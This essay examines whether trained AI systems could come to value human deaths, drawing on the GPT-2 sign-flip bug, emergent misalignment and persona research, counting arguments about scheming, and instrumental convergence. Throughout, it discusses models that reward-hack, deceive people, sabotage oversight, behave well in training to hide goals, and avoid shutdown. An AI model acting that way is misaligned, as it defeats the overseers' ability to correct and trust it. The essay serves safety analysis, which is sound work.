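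## What do trained AI systems show about the goals a mind can have?

Engineers choose the rewards that shape an AI system, which nobody did for the human brain. They can train copies of the same system on different rewards and compare the results.

### The same algorithm with different rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The learning works the same way whatever the reward is given for. A programmer could give a point for every simulated villager who survives or for every one who dies, without changing the rest of the code.

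Dung sees an analogue of the orthogonality thesis in AI training. Engineers can train a system to excel at maximising more or less any reward function, so he concludes that its skill and its reward are independent. Even a large, sophisticated model can learn to maximise something as simple as a video game score. The resulting behaviour doesn't have to make sense either. Game-playing programs have often collected points without playing as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely.

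This argument doesn't depend on a swappable utility function, because training shapes the program's skills and aims together. Dung also uses the argument to explain why a machine might never reconsider its goal, even though humans sometimes reconsider theirs. He compares the goal to our drive for oxygen, which we keep however much we reflect on it.

Dung adds that the reward can't be too rare. A program that earned a point only after killing everyone in a town would probably never earn one by trial and error, so it would have nothing to learn from. Engineers can get around this by rewarding steps along the way, such as getting past a locked door. Dung also uses "goal" to mean only a pattern in what a system does. He mentions a view that systems that learn purely from labelled examples can't have goals at all, in which case his argument wouldn't apply to them.

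A trained system may not end up wanting whatever earned the reward. Suppose engineers reward a program for each death in a simulated town, where living people appear as green dots and dead people as grey ones. After training, the program might want people dead. It might instead want grey dots or a high reward, or it might only have a habit of opening the gas valve whenever it sees a town. All four versions would earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone couldn't determine which one emerged. To tell them apart, the engineers would have to change the simulation, for example by adding a button that turns dots grey without killing anyone, giving the program access to the reward counter, or removing the valve.

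Dung could reply that all four have the same goal in his thin sense, at least during training. But whether a machine values deaths depends on what it would do in situations where the four would act differently. Reinforcement learning therefore gives good evidence that a machine can become skilled at causing deaths, and weaker evidence that it would value them. Anyone trying to build a kind machine faces the same problem, because a program trained to save lives might value only green dots.

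### A sign error at OpenAI

In 2019 a programming mistake at OpenAI reversed what a version of the language model GPT-2 was learning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes the project, an early attempt to train a language model on human judgements. One of the model's tasks was to continue a passage in a positive tone. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four continuations at a time, and about 5,000 of these choices were enough for good results.

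A second program, called a reward model, learned to predict the human ratings. GPT-2 then learned to write text that the reward model rated highly. A model trained this way can drift into strange strings of words that score well, so the team subtracted a penalty from the predicted rating for moving away from GPT-2's original writing. If r is the predicted rating, d the distance from the original model and β the strength of the penalty, GPT-2 was learning to maximise r − β × d.

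While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Presumably the first flip reversed the whole formula, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty. The table illustrates this with invented ratings and distances, with β set to 1.

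| Text | r | d | As intended: r − d | Everything reversed: −r + d | With the bug: −r − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Fluent and vile | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

The team had told the labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to stop a production line.

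This resembles Armstrong's anti-agent, whose utility function is the negative of another agent's, except that nobody meant to build it. The model learned the reversed task in the same way as the original one. But it produced obscene writing, not violence, and it may have had no goal, only a habit of writing in one genre. If its goal had been low ratings, it would have switched to another kind of text as soon as that text scored even lower.

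Ratings can also become reversed without a bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes training on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, to see whether harmful preferences spread. It reports a much stronger effect in reward models than in any language model trained on the same pairs. If engineers then used a corrupted reward model to train another system, that system could learn to seek bad outcomes even though the code was correct.

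### When bad code makes a bad model

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for computer code with answers that contained security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as "stereotypically malicious responses" to unrelated questions.

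As a control, Betley's team also fine-tuned the model on the same flawed code presented as material for a computer security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment largely disappeared with this framing. The code was almost identical, so learning to write flawed code can't have been enough to cause the misalignment. The difference was in what the flaws suggested about the writer's intentions.

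Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. For example, when someone asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

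The study's definition of misalignment covers malicious intent to harm or control humans and any encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Of the 44 test questions, only three were about the model's opinion of humans, such as what is worst about them and how to fix it, while ten were about health. A model could therefore score high on misalignment without showing any sign of wanting people dead. The kind of training also affected the results. Models trained on flawed code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

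The malice that appears after fine-tuning on bad answers was not simply hidden by safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been given any safety training. It scored 7% for misalignment because of problems in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it was not broadly malicious. After fine-tuning on bad answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same fine-tuning.

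The team also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, rewarding it for wrong answers. It too became misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

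Other researchers question how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and then aligned again over repeated cycles. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores shift substantially when different judges grade the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. That distinction matters for judging motives, because a model that recommends a fatal dose may mean harm or may just have become worse at medicine.

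### The villains a model has read about

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what a language model is processing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks these lists into components that people can often interpret. They compared 2.1 million components before and after fine-tuning, selected 1,000 candidates, and narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

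The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models made them behave better. Many of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire. A role, such as a "bad boy" persona, also sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of the misaligned reasoning models.

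Wang and colleagues think models learn many characters from the text they first train on, because predicting a villain's next line requires some idea of what the villain is like. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and those characters tend to behave badly in other situations too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these characters by searching a million web documents for text linked to the components that caused misalignment in four openly available models. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and people using their power to do harm. Strengthening individual components made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

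*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an even more direct test. The researchers found a small set of directions in a model's activations that represented such characters before any fine-tuning. When they removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added the directions to a model that had not been through the fine-tuning, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning drew on characters the model already had rather than creating a new one.

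### Why the misbehaviour spreads

One explanation is that a model treats its training data as evidence about the sort of author it is imitating. Suppose there are two kinds of author, malicious and helpful, and the model starts with a 1% probability that the author is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious author hides a flaw in 90% of answers and a helpful one in 10%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by nine, so three flawed answers raise the probability from 1% to about 88%. In a security course, both kinds of author would include the flaws on purpose, so the flaws would not change the odds.

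These numbers are illustrative, but the explanation fits Betley's control. It also fits another result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increased broad misalignment. Someone who writes only bad code may be a careless programmer, but someone who also gives dangerous advice about medicine and money looks like a bad person.

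Being malicious everywhere may also be simpler to learn than being malicious about one topic. A model that misbehaves only when someone asks for code has to learn an exception as well as the misbehaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to find a model that had learned its narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could also predict how aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning by using its activations on the test questions before fine-tuning. This again suggests that much of the pattern was already there. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, why models generalise this broadly is still contested.

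If these explanations are right, a model could become hostile to humans just by learning to do something that hostile characters are especially likely to do, even though nobody trained it to be hostile. Unlike the fighters who came to enjoy killing by doing it repeatedly, the model might become hostile without any examples of killing in its fine-tuning data.

### When models learn to cheat

All these experiments used data that people had deliberately made bad. A more natural cause of misalignment is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment clearly increased when models learned to do this, but not in training runs where they never learned it.

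The researchers largely prevented the increase in misalignment by including training prompts that presented cheating as acceptable. These models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. As with the security course, the effect of learning the behaviour depended on its context.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model on documents that said reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but this did not protect it from emergent misalignment. A belief that a model states and defends may therefore have little influence on how the model generalises, and the same could be true of a wish it states.

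Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0% for misalignment on their main test, but it deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Both could be means to an end, since a model that cheats does better if nobody catches it. Researchers could test this by telling the model that cheating is allowed and that nobody will penalise it. If it then stopped deceiving people, the deception was probably instrumental.

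### Would a model pay for a death?

Bad answers in conversation are weak evidence of how a model would trade one outcome against another. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to measuring this by fitting utility functions to 23 models' choices among 500 outcomes. The functions described larger models' choices better. GPT-4o weighted lives in different countries unequally and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. That preference is selfish, but it is very different from valuing the American's death.

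One of their experiments could help detect a hostile terminal goal, although they did not design it for that. They described 20 situations in which a starting point could lead to either of two final outcomes, and checked whether the value a model gave the starting point matched the average value it gave the outcomes, weighted by how likely each was. Suppose a model gives the good outcome 10 points and the bad one 0. If a starting point has a 70% chance of leading to the good outcome, a model that values it only as a means should give it 7 points. The larger models came closer to this pattern. If a model gave a massacre 9 points when its consequences were worth only 7, the other 2 might be value it placed on the killing itself.

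The larger models were also strongly averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the fitted utilities affect open-ended answers as well as A-or-B choices.

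Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that having a favoured outcome at stake affected how well models wrote, but models did write worse when success would fund something harmful. Judges preferred the harmful-cause version to one with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, and only 29.9% of the time for grant abstracts. The models seem to have held back, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a hostile goal. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so the weaker writing may have been a partial refusal rather than concern for the victims.

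Critics also dispute that models become more consistent as they grow. On the strict test that Ajayi and colleagues devised, GPT-5.4 mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, passing on 74.3% of comparisons when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning first helped more than size did, and raised the smallest version's score from 25.3% to 58.2%. These results cover only one family of models, but they count against the idea that greater capability reliably brings more settled values.

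*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which how consistent models' values appeared depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results, and the preferences inferred from those choices described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. To find out whether a model values human deaths, we should therefore look at what it chooses when the choice requires it to give something up.

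### Terminal goal, means or character?

When a model says that it wants humans dead, it may see the deaths as useful for something else, it may be playing a character who wants them, or it may want them itself whichever character it plays. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by testing whether the model still says this when the deaths would bring no other benefit and when it is given a different role.

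| Reason for the hostile choice | If the deaths bring no other benefit | If the model plays a kind character |
|---|---|---|
| The deaths are a means | It stops choosing them | It may still choose them if they are useful enough |
| It is playing a character who wants deaths | It still chooses them | It stops choosing them |
| It has a hostile terminal goal of its own | It still chooses them | It still chooses them, perhaps secretly |

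The persona experiments favour the second explanation for emergent misalignment. Removing the villainous characters prevented the behaviour, and adding them produced it. Many answers also suggest a caricature, since someone who wanted to hurt people would do better with subtle lies than with advice to rob a bank. But the experiments didn't test whether any model would give up anything to bring about human deaths, so the model may have been playing someone who only talks like a villain.

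The difference between a character and the model playing it can also be small in practice. A model that plays a murderer while controlling a laboratory could kill people. If it searched for new ways to kill, overcame obstacles and gave up other benefits to do it, it would want deaths in the action-based sense for as long as it played the part. If it never stopped playing the part, it would be hard to distinguish from a model with a hostile terminal goal of its own.

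We could adapt Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition to test whether a misaligned model values killing for its own sake. The model would write essays after being told that the winning entry would lead to the deaths of strangers, serious damage to an empty building, or nothing at all. None of these results would help the model, and nobody would praise it for being wicked. If it wrote best when winning would kill people, that would suggest it valued the deaths and not just destruction. Researchers could then repeat the competition with the model in several other roles. The model would have to believe the consequences were real, which would be difficult if it had read about similar experiments. A clever model might also hide its goal by writing equally good essays each time.

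Looking at a model's activations may help reveal what its behaviour doesn't show. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model failed any of their behavioural tests. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat and scored 0%. But this component represents a type of character, so it could be active while a model writes a crime novel, and it might not respond to a hostile goal unlike anything in fiction.

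The misalignment was also easy to remove. In one experiment, fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This suggests that the behaviour was not deeply ingrained, but it could still have come from either a character or a terminal goal. Even a terminal goal might be easy to remove from these models, because they could not refuse retraining the way Gandhi could refuse the pill.

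### Does good behaviour count against the thesis?

Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from trained models. The most capable ones usually refuse to help with murder and can discuss ethics intelligently. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had values more similar to one another and were more averse to coercive power. Emergent misalignment suggests that a model's values are closely connected, since teaching it to write bad code also affected what it said about money and politics. If so, it might be difficult to train a model that wants humans dead but is otherwise decent and sensible. This would support Railton's suggestion that general learning brings moral learning with it.

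However, the connection can spread bad behaviour as well as good, so a little bad advice can spoil a model's whole character just as a little good advice can repair it. Similar values in large models also don't show that intelligence produces those values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. Because their training data overlap, 23 models count as far fewer than 23 independent minds, just as billions of human brains count as far fewer than billions. Companies also train their models to behave well, so we would expect good behaviour from released models even if intelligence had nothing to do with it.

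The version of GPT-4o without safety training is better evidence for the hopeful view, because it was not broadly malicious. Human writing and training to be helpful may be enough to produce fairly decent behaviour. That would bear on the likelihood claim, but it wouldn't rule out a hostile mind made by another method.

Critics of the existence claim would need evidence that hostile goals damage a model's abilities. The results so far don't suggest this, though they are limited. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and still wrote coherently 99% of the time. Writing coherently is much easier than planning a massacre, so this doesn't rule out damage to more demanding skills. Researchers could compare a hostile model with a harmless one given the same amount of extra training, and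 test both on long, difficult plans that don't involve hurting anyone. Railton's view would look stronger if the hostile model consistently did worse, but if it did equally well, it would be hard to maintain that intelligence depends on decent goals.

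## How likely is such a goal compared with indifference to human life?

How common it is for minds to value killing humans depends on what makes the minds, which might be evolution, a company training a language model, or someone deliberately building a killer. Similarly, a deck of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, but nearly every new deck comes in the same one because of how the factory packs it. Someone who knew only the number of possible orders could not have predicted that.

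### Counting goals

The counting argument is an attempt to estimate a probability without knowing much about the process that produces a mind's goals. The argument is that a superintelligence will probably be dangerous because so few possible goals are compatible with human survival. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) discusses a version in which this holds unless we have good reason to think that training strongly favours the compatible goals.

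Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a more careful version of this argument, about "schemers", AIs that do well in training because they expect this to bring them or other AIs power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since power would help with most goals. An AI that does well for some other reason needs a more specific goal, such as wanting to do the task. In a strict version of the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which we should take the possibility seriously because training could produce a schemer in many ways, unless we learn why it would avoid them. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use present methods to train AIs that are capable of it.

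In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They describe a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, so an enormous number of rules give the right answers to those 992 sums and the wrong answers to nearly all the others. By the argument's logic, the network should have learned one of these bad rules, but it could add pairs it had never seen. Networks can learn bad rules, since researchers have deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such networks even though they are often very similar to the good ones it finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

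The parody shows that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training will produce. Whether the parody justifies a figure as low as 0.1% is less clear. The success of ordinary networks shows that training tends to find rules that work on new examples. A schemer would also answer new sums correctly until it had a chance to seize power, because wrong answers would expose it. To rule out schemers, we would need to know more about which kinds of rule training favours. Belrose and Pope suggest that it favours networks whose behaviour changes little when their input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a chance to escape.

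The probability that a random goal is kind also depends on how we choose at random. Suppose we draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through that point at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applies this problem, known as Bertrand's paradox, to AI. Kind goals may be more common, or less common, among random descriptions of goals than among random settings of a network's connections.

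A commenter on that post objected that kind goals would be rare under almost any method of choosing goals at random, unless we built in a lot of specific information. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave the example of legs. Hardly any of the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The commenter may well be right about random choices, but training on billions of pages of human writing does build in a lot of specific information. The dispute is about how that information affects a model's goals.

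Even if the counting argument is sound, it doesn't support the idea that AIs will want to kill people for its own sake. If kind goals are rare because they are specific, hostile goals are rare for the same reason. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AIs that value an AI takeover for its own sake. Scheming seems plausible to him largely because so many different goals could lead to it, and assuming one particular goal removes that reason. His question about that assumption, "why privilege this hypothesis?", also applies to the idea that AIs will value human deaths for their own sake.

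### The cost of a minus sign

We can make the comparison more precise by giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. Under a simplicity prior, like the one AIXI uses for possible worlds, each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability before we consider any evidence.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the goal of keeping as many humans alive as possible. Reversing this goal only requires a minus sign in front of it, which might take 3 bits. The reversed goal is 103 bits long, so it is 2³ = 8 times less likely. The minus sign would still take 3 bits if the original goal were a million bits long. Under this prior, a wish to harm humans is therefore not much rarer than the matching wish to help them.

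However, most of those 100 bits define what a human is and what it means to be alive. A goal such as making as much helium as possible needs neither definition and might take only 40 bits.

| Goal | Length in bits | Probability compared with keeping humans alive |
|---|---|---|
| Make as much helium as possible | 40 | About 10¹⁸ times as likely |
| Keep as many humans alive as possible | 100 | The same |
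| Keep as few humans alive as possible | 103 | 1/8 as likely |
| Give people everything they value | 1,000 | About 10⁻²⁷¹ times as likely |

With these invented lengths, an AI that wanted helium would be about nine billion billion times as likely as one that wanted people dead. The last row is less comforting, because human values are complicated and a goal that captured all of them would be much longer than one that only counted deaths. A hostile goal could then be far more likely than a fully good one, although both would be extremely unlikely compared with the helium goal.

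Small changes to the lengths greatly change the result. If the minus sign took 10 bits, the hostile goal would be 1,024 times rarer than its opposite instead of 8 times. The choice of language matters more. A model trained on billions of pages about people already has the concept of a human and might need only a few bits to refer to it. For that model, "dead humans" could be as short as "helium", and helium would lose its advantage. Belrose and Pope point out that things with short descriptions are more likely only if the language gives short descriptions to likely things. We would have to know which goals were likely before we could choose the right language.

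Training also makes many small changes to a network and keeps those that improve its results, rather than picking a goal from such a list. Suppose we start with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the helpful goal over the hostile one, and observe behaviour in training that is 1,000 times as likely from a helpful AI as from a hostile one. The odds become 8,000 to 1. But if the hostile AI knows that it is in training and behaves well to avoid being changed, both AIs are equally likely to behave this way, and the odds stay at 8 to 1. Good behaviour is therefore much better evidence about the goals of an AI that doesn't yet understand its situation.

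A hostile AI that hid in this way might not stay hostile. Carlsmith discusses an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that once a schemer behaves well whatever it wants, its goal no longer affects its performance, so further training could let the goal drift. A desire for human deaths could turn into a desire for helium. The reverse could also happen, but it is less likely if drift favours simple goals.

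In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates why a reversed goal may be a remote possibility even if it is easy to describe. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the possible sets of values that favour crime without making him any more likely to be a criminal.

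How likely an AI is to value killing humans, compared with being indifferent to them, depends on how people build it. Thorstad's values come from a lifetime of learning, and no single error would reverse them. But if a program's goal is written as an explicit formula, one wrong character may be enough to reverse it.

### Ways to end up with a hostile goal

Someone might create a hostile AI on purpose, since a few people do want to hurt others on a large scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) mentions Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine High School killers, who wrote extensively about wanting to torture people and to be free to kill without consequences. In April 2023 an anonymous user launched ChaosGPT, a program that repeatedly prompted one of OpenAI's language models to pursue a list of goals, including destroying humanity.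 It searched the web and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but it harmed nobody.

ChaosGPT's goal was a line of text that its user could have deleted, and the model it relied on could do very little by itself. A more capable system could do more with the same instruction, if it complied. A designer who wanted a system to value deaths regardless of its instructions would have to train it, and might instead end up with a machine that valued grey dots on a screen. Still, it is easier to imagine people creating such a goal deliberately than by accident, because they would check the results and try again. The probability depends mainly on whether people who want to do this get control of a very capable system. A government might also build a hostile machine to deter attackers, without wanting anyone dead.

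Second, someone might try to build a kind AI but get the sign of its goal wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Sotala and Gloor warn that if an AI is trying to maximise V, its representation of what humans value, a small accidental change could make it maximise −V.

Reversing the sign of an AI's goal might not make it want to kill people. Sotala and Gloor use a simple scale on which a mostly happy life counts as 1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. A town of 1,000 people then scores 1,000 if everyone is happy, 0 if nobody exists and −1,000 if everyone is miserable. With the sign reversed, misery scores 1,000 and an empty town still scores 0, so the AI would keep people alive and make them suffer. It would want them dead only if its original goal had been something like maximizing the number of survivors.

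Sign errors do happen, but a weak system with a reversed goal is easy to spot, as the obscene version of GPT-2 was. The danger is greater if the error occurs in a system that can already hide its goal. Sotala and Gloor discuss Yudkowsky's proposed precaution of never giving an AI a complete description of human values. If the AI has no information about which situations are worse than death, reversing its goal can't make it aim for them, but it also can't aim for everything people value.

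A nearly correct goal could also cause great harm without any reversal. Sotala and Gloor give the example of doctors in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned its values from them might leave women in pain to prevent such dreams. It would not want the pain, so its goal would not be hostile. But many people today think that criminals should suffer severely, and some want this even when it deters nobody. An AI that learned this attitude accurately would have a terminal goal of harming some humans. Its hostility would be limited to people it considered guilty, though its idea of guilt might be broader than ours.

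Imitation is the route with the most direct evidence, since researchers have repeatedly made language models act like villains by training them on bad answers. It seems fairly likely that capable models will sometimes come to act this way by accident. They are less likely to keep wanting deaths once they stop playing the villain, because the behaviour has so far been easy to remove. But an AI could do terrible damage before anyone removed the behaviour.

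Finally, an AI might learn to kill as a means to another goal and come to value killing for its own sake. Thorstad describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well as the chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An AI trained to win battles could come to value killing in the same way, if killing had nearly always helped it win.

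Carlsmith illustrates this kind of change with a thought experiment. You can earn a fortune for charity by stacking bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine continually adjusts your brain to make you better at it. You started out wanting to help a charity, but you might well come back obsessed with bricks. Similarly, a military AI might start out valuing its country's safety and receive millions of adjustments that make it better at killing.

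The human fighters who came to enjoy violence with repetition make this more plausible, though they had human brains. A weapon would probably learn a narrower goal than killing humans in general, because its training would reward it for attacking enemies and penalise it for shooting its own side. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a game in which an agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. Engineers could similarly include battles that an AI could win only by sparing people, which might weaken any link between killing and success. This would be harder for real wars than for a simple game.

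Each of these routes needs something fairly specific to happen. Indifference requires only that nobody succeeds in making the AI care about people.

### Killing without hatred

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. An AI whose final goal is to make helium can't make any if people switch it off, and it can make more if it controls their power stations. If killing people is the surest way to avoid being switched off and to take control of the power stations, the AI has a reason to kill them without caring whether they live or die.

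Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also predict that AIs will cause human extinction without hating humans. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique that disputes their evidence, describes them as expecting AIs to kill everyone "as a side effect of pursuing their alien objectives".

An AI could care about people a little and still kill them all. Suppose it counts each human death as a loss of 1,000 paperclips. Eight billion deaths would then count as a loss of eight trillion paperclips. At a gram each, these would weigh eight million tonnes, about as much steel as the world makes in two days. An AI that could turn much of the Earth into paperclips would gain far more than it lost. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", because a large enough gain in one goal outweighs the value the agent places on people. The AIs that might kill us as a means therefore include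 some that care about us weakly, as well as those that are indifferent.

Thorstad doubts that many AIs would have such goals. He divides Bostrom's claim into stages. Power may help agents achieve a wide range of goals, but it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, because they may have other goals that conflict with pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his projects, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. And agents that do pursue power may not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control, just as most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

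He also thinks that language models understand human instructions too well to follow them in disastrous ways. He told GPT-4o that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A refusal is better than agreement, but it is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do, since a model's stated beliefs can have little effect on how it behaves elsewhere.

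Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a certain kind of model, most ways of assigning rewards to situations make it better for an agent to keep its options open. An agent that has been switched off has only one option left, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that this is another counting argument. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Dreamland offers so many options that the same theorem implies most reward functions favour going there. If we expect a sensible agent to see that those states are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

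*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, partly defends the claim that power is a convergent goal. It treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. Suppose an agent can go through one door and choose among outcomes A, B and C, or through another and choose between only A and B. We know only that it likes one of the three best. There is a one in three chance that its favorite is C, in which case it takes the first door. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it picks one at random. The agent therefore takes the first door, which leaves it with more power, two-thirds of the time.

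But Tarsney also proves that some choices can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With one kind of power, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others with a 1 in 12 chance. Suppose also that one agent likes nine of the outcomes and another likes only one. The table shows each agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

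| Agent | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine outcomes | 100% | About 92% |
| Happy with one outcome | About 11% | 25% |

The easily pleased agent prefers the first kind of power and the demanding one prefers the second, so we can't predict what an agent will do without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would suit almost any goal. It is less useful for predicting what AIs will do in a world of many competing powers, where seeking control is risky and requires sacrifices.

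The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. According to Thorstad, he agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also argues that we can't show that AIs will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about their goals. Tarsney accepts that real AIs may not have anything like random goals, and that one agent can have power without reducing another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza will all happily accept any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

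These criticisms weaken the case that indifferent AIs would kill us, but they don't make hostile AIs any more likely. Even if only one in a thousand indifferent AIs had a reason to kill everyone, that could still be a greater danger than AIs that wanted us dead for its own sake. We don't have reliable figures for either. But an indifferent AI could be dangerous if its goal simply left people out and they got in its way, while a hostile AI's goal would have to specifically include their death or suffering. Indifference therefore seems much more likely, unless someone deliberately tries to build an AI that wants people dead or training teaches an AI to want that.

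### Would it make a deal?

People could sometimes bargain with an indifferent agent. Suppose that gassing the 1,000 people in the town beside the factory would let the AI make 300 more paperclips. If they can offer it 400 paperclips to leave them alone, it will accept. An AI that also values each death as much as two paperclips would gain the equivalent of 2,300 paperclips by killing them, so it would refuse any offer below that. An AI that values only deaths would refuse any number of paperclips.

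A deal works only if the townspeople have something the AI can't take more easily by force. A superintelligence might kill them and keep the 400 paperclips as well, so deals are most useful while humans still have power, or if an indifferent AI is unsure whether it would win a fight.

An indifferent AI might also ignore people. If it could get everything it wanted from the asteroids, it would have no reason to come back for the inhabitants of a remote island. Staying out of an indifferent AI's way and having nothing it needs helps, but this would not protect people from an AI that wanted to kill everyone. They would need to be able to hide from it or defeat it.

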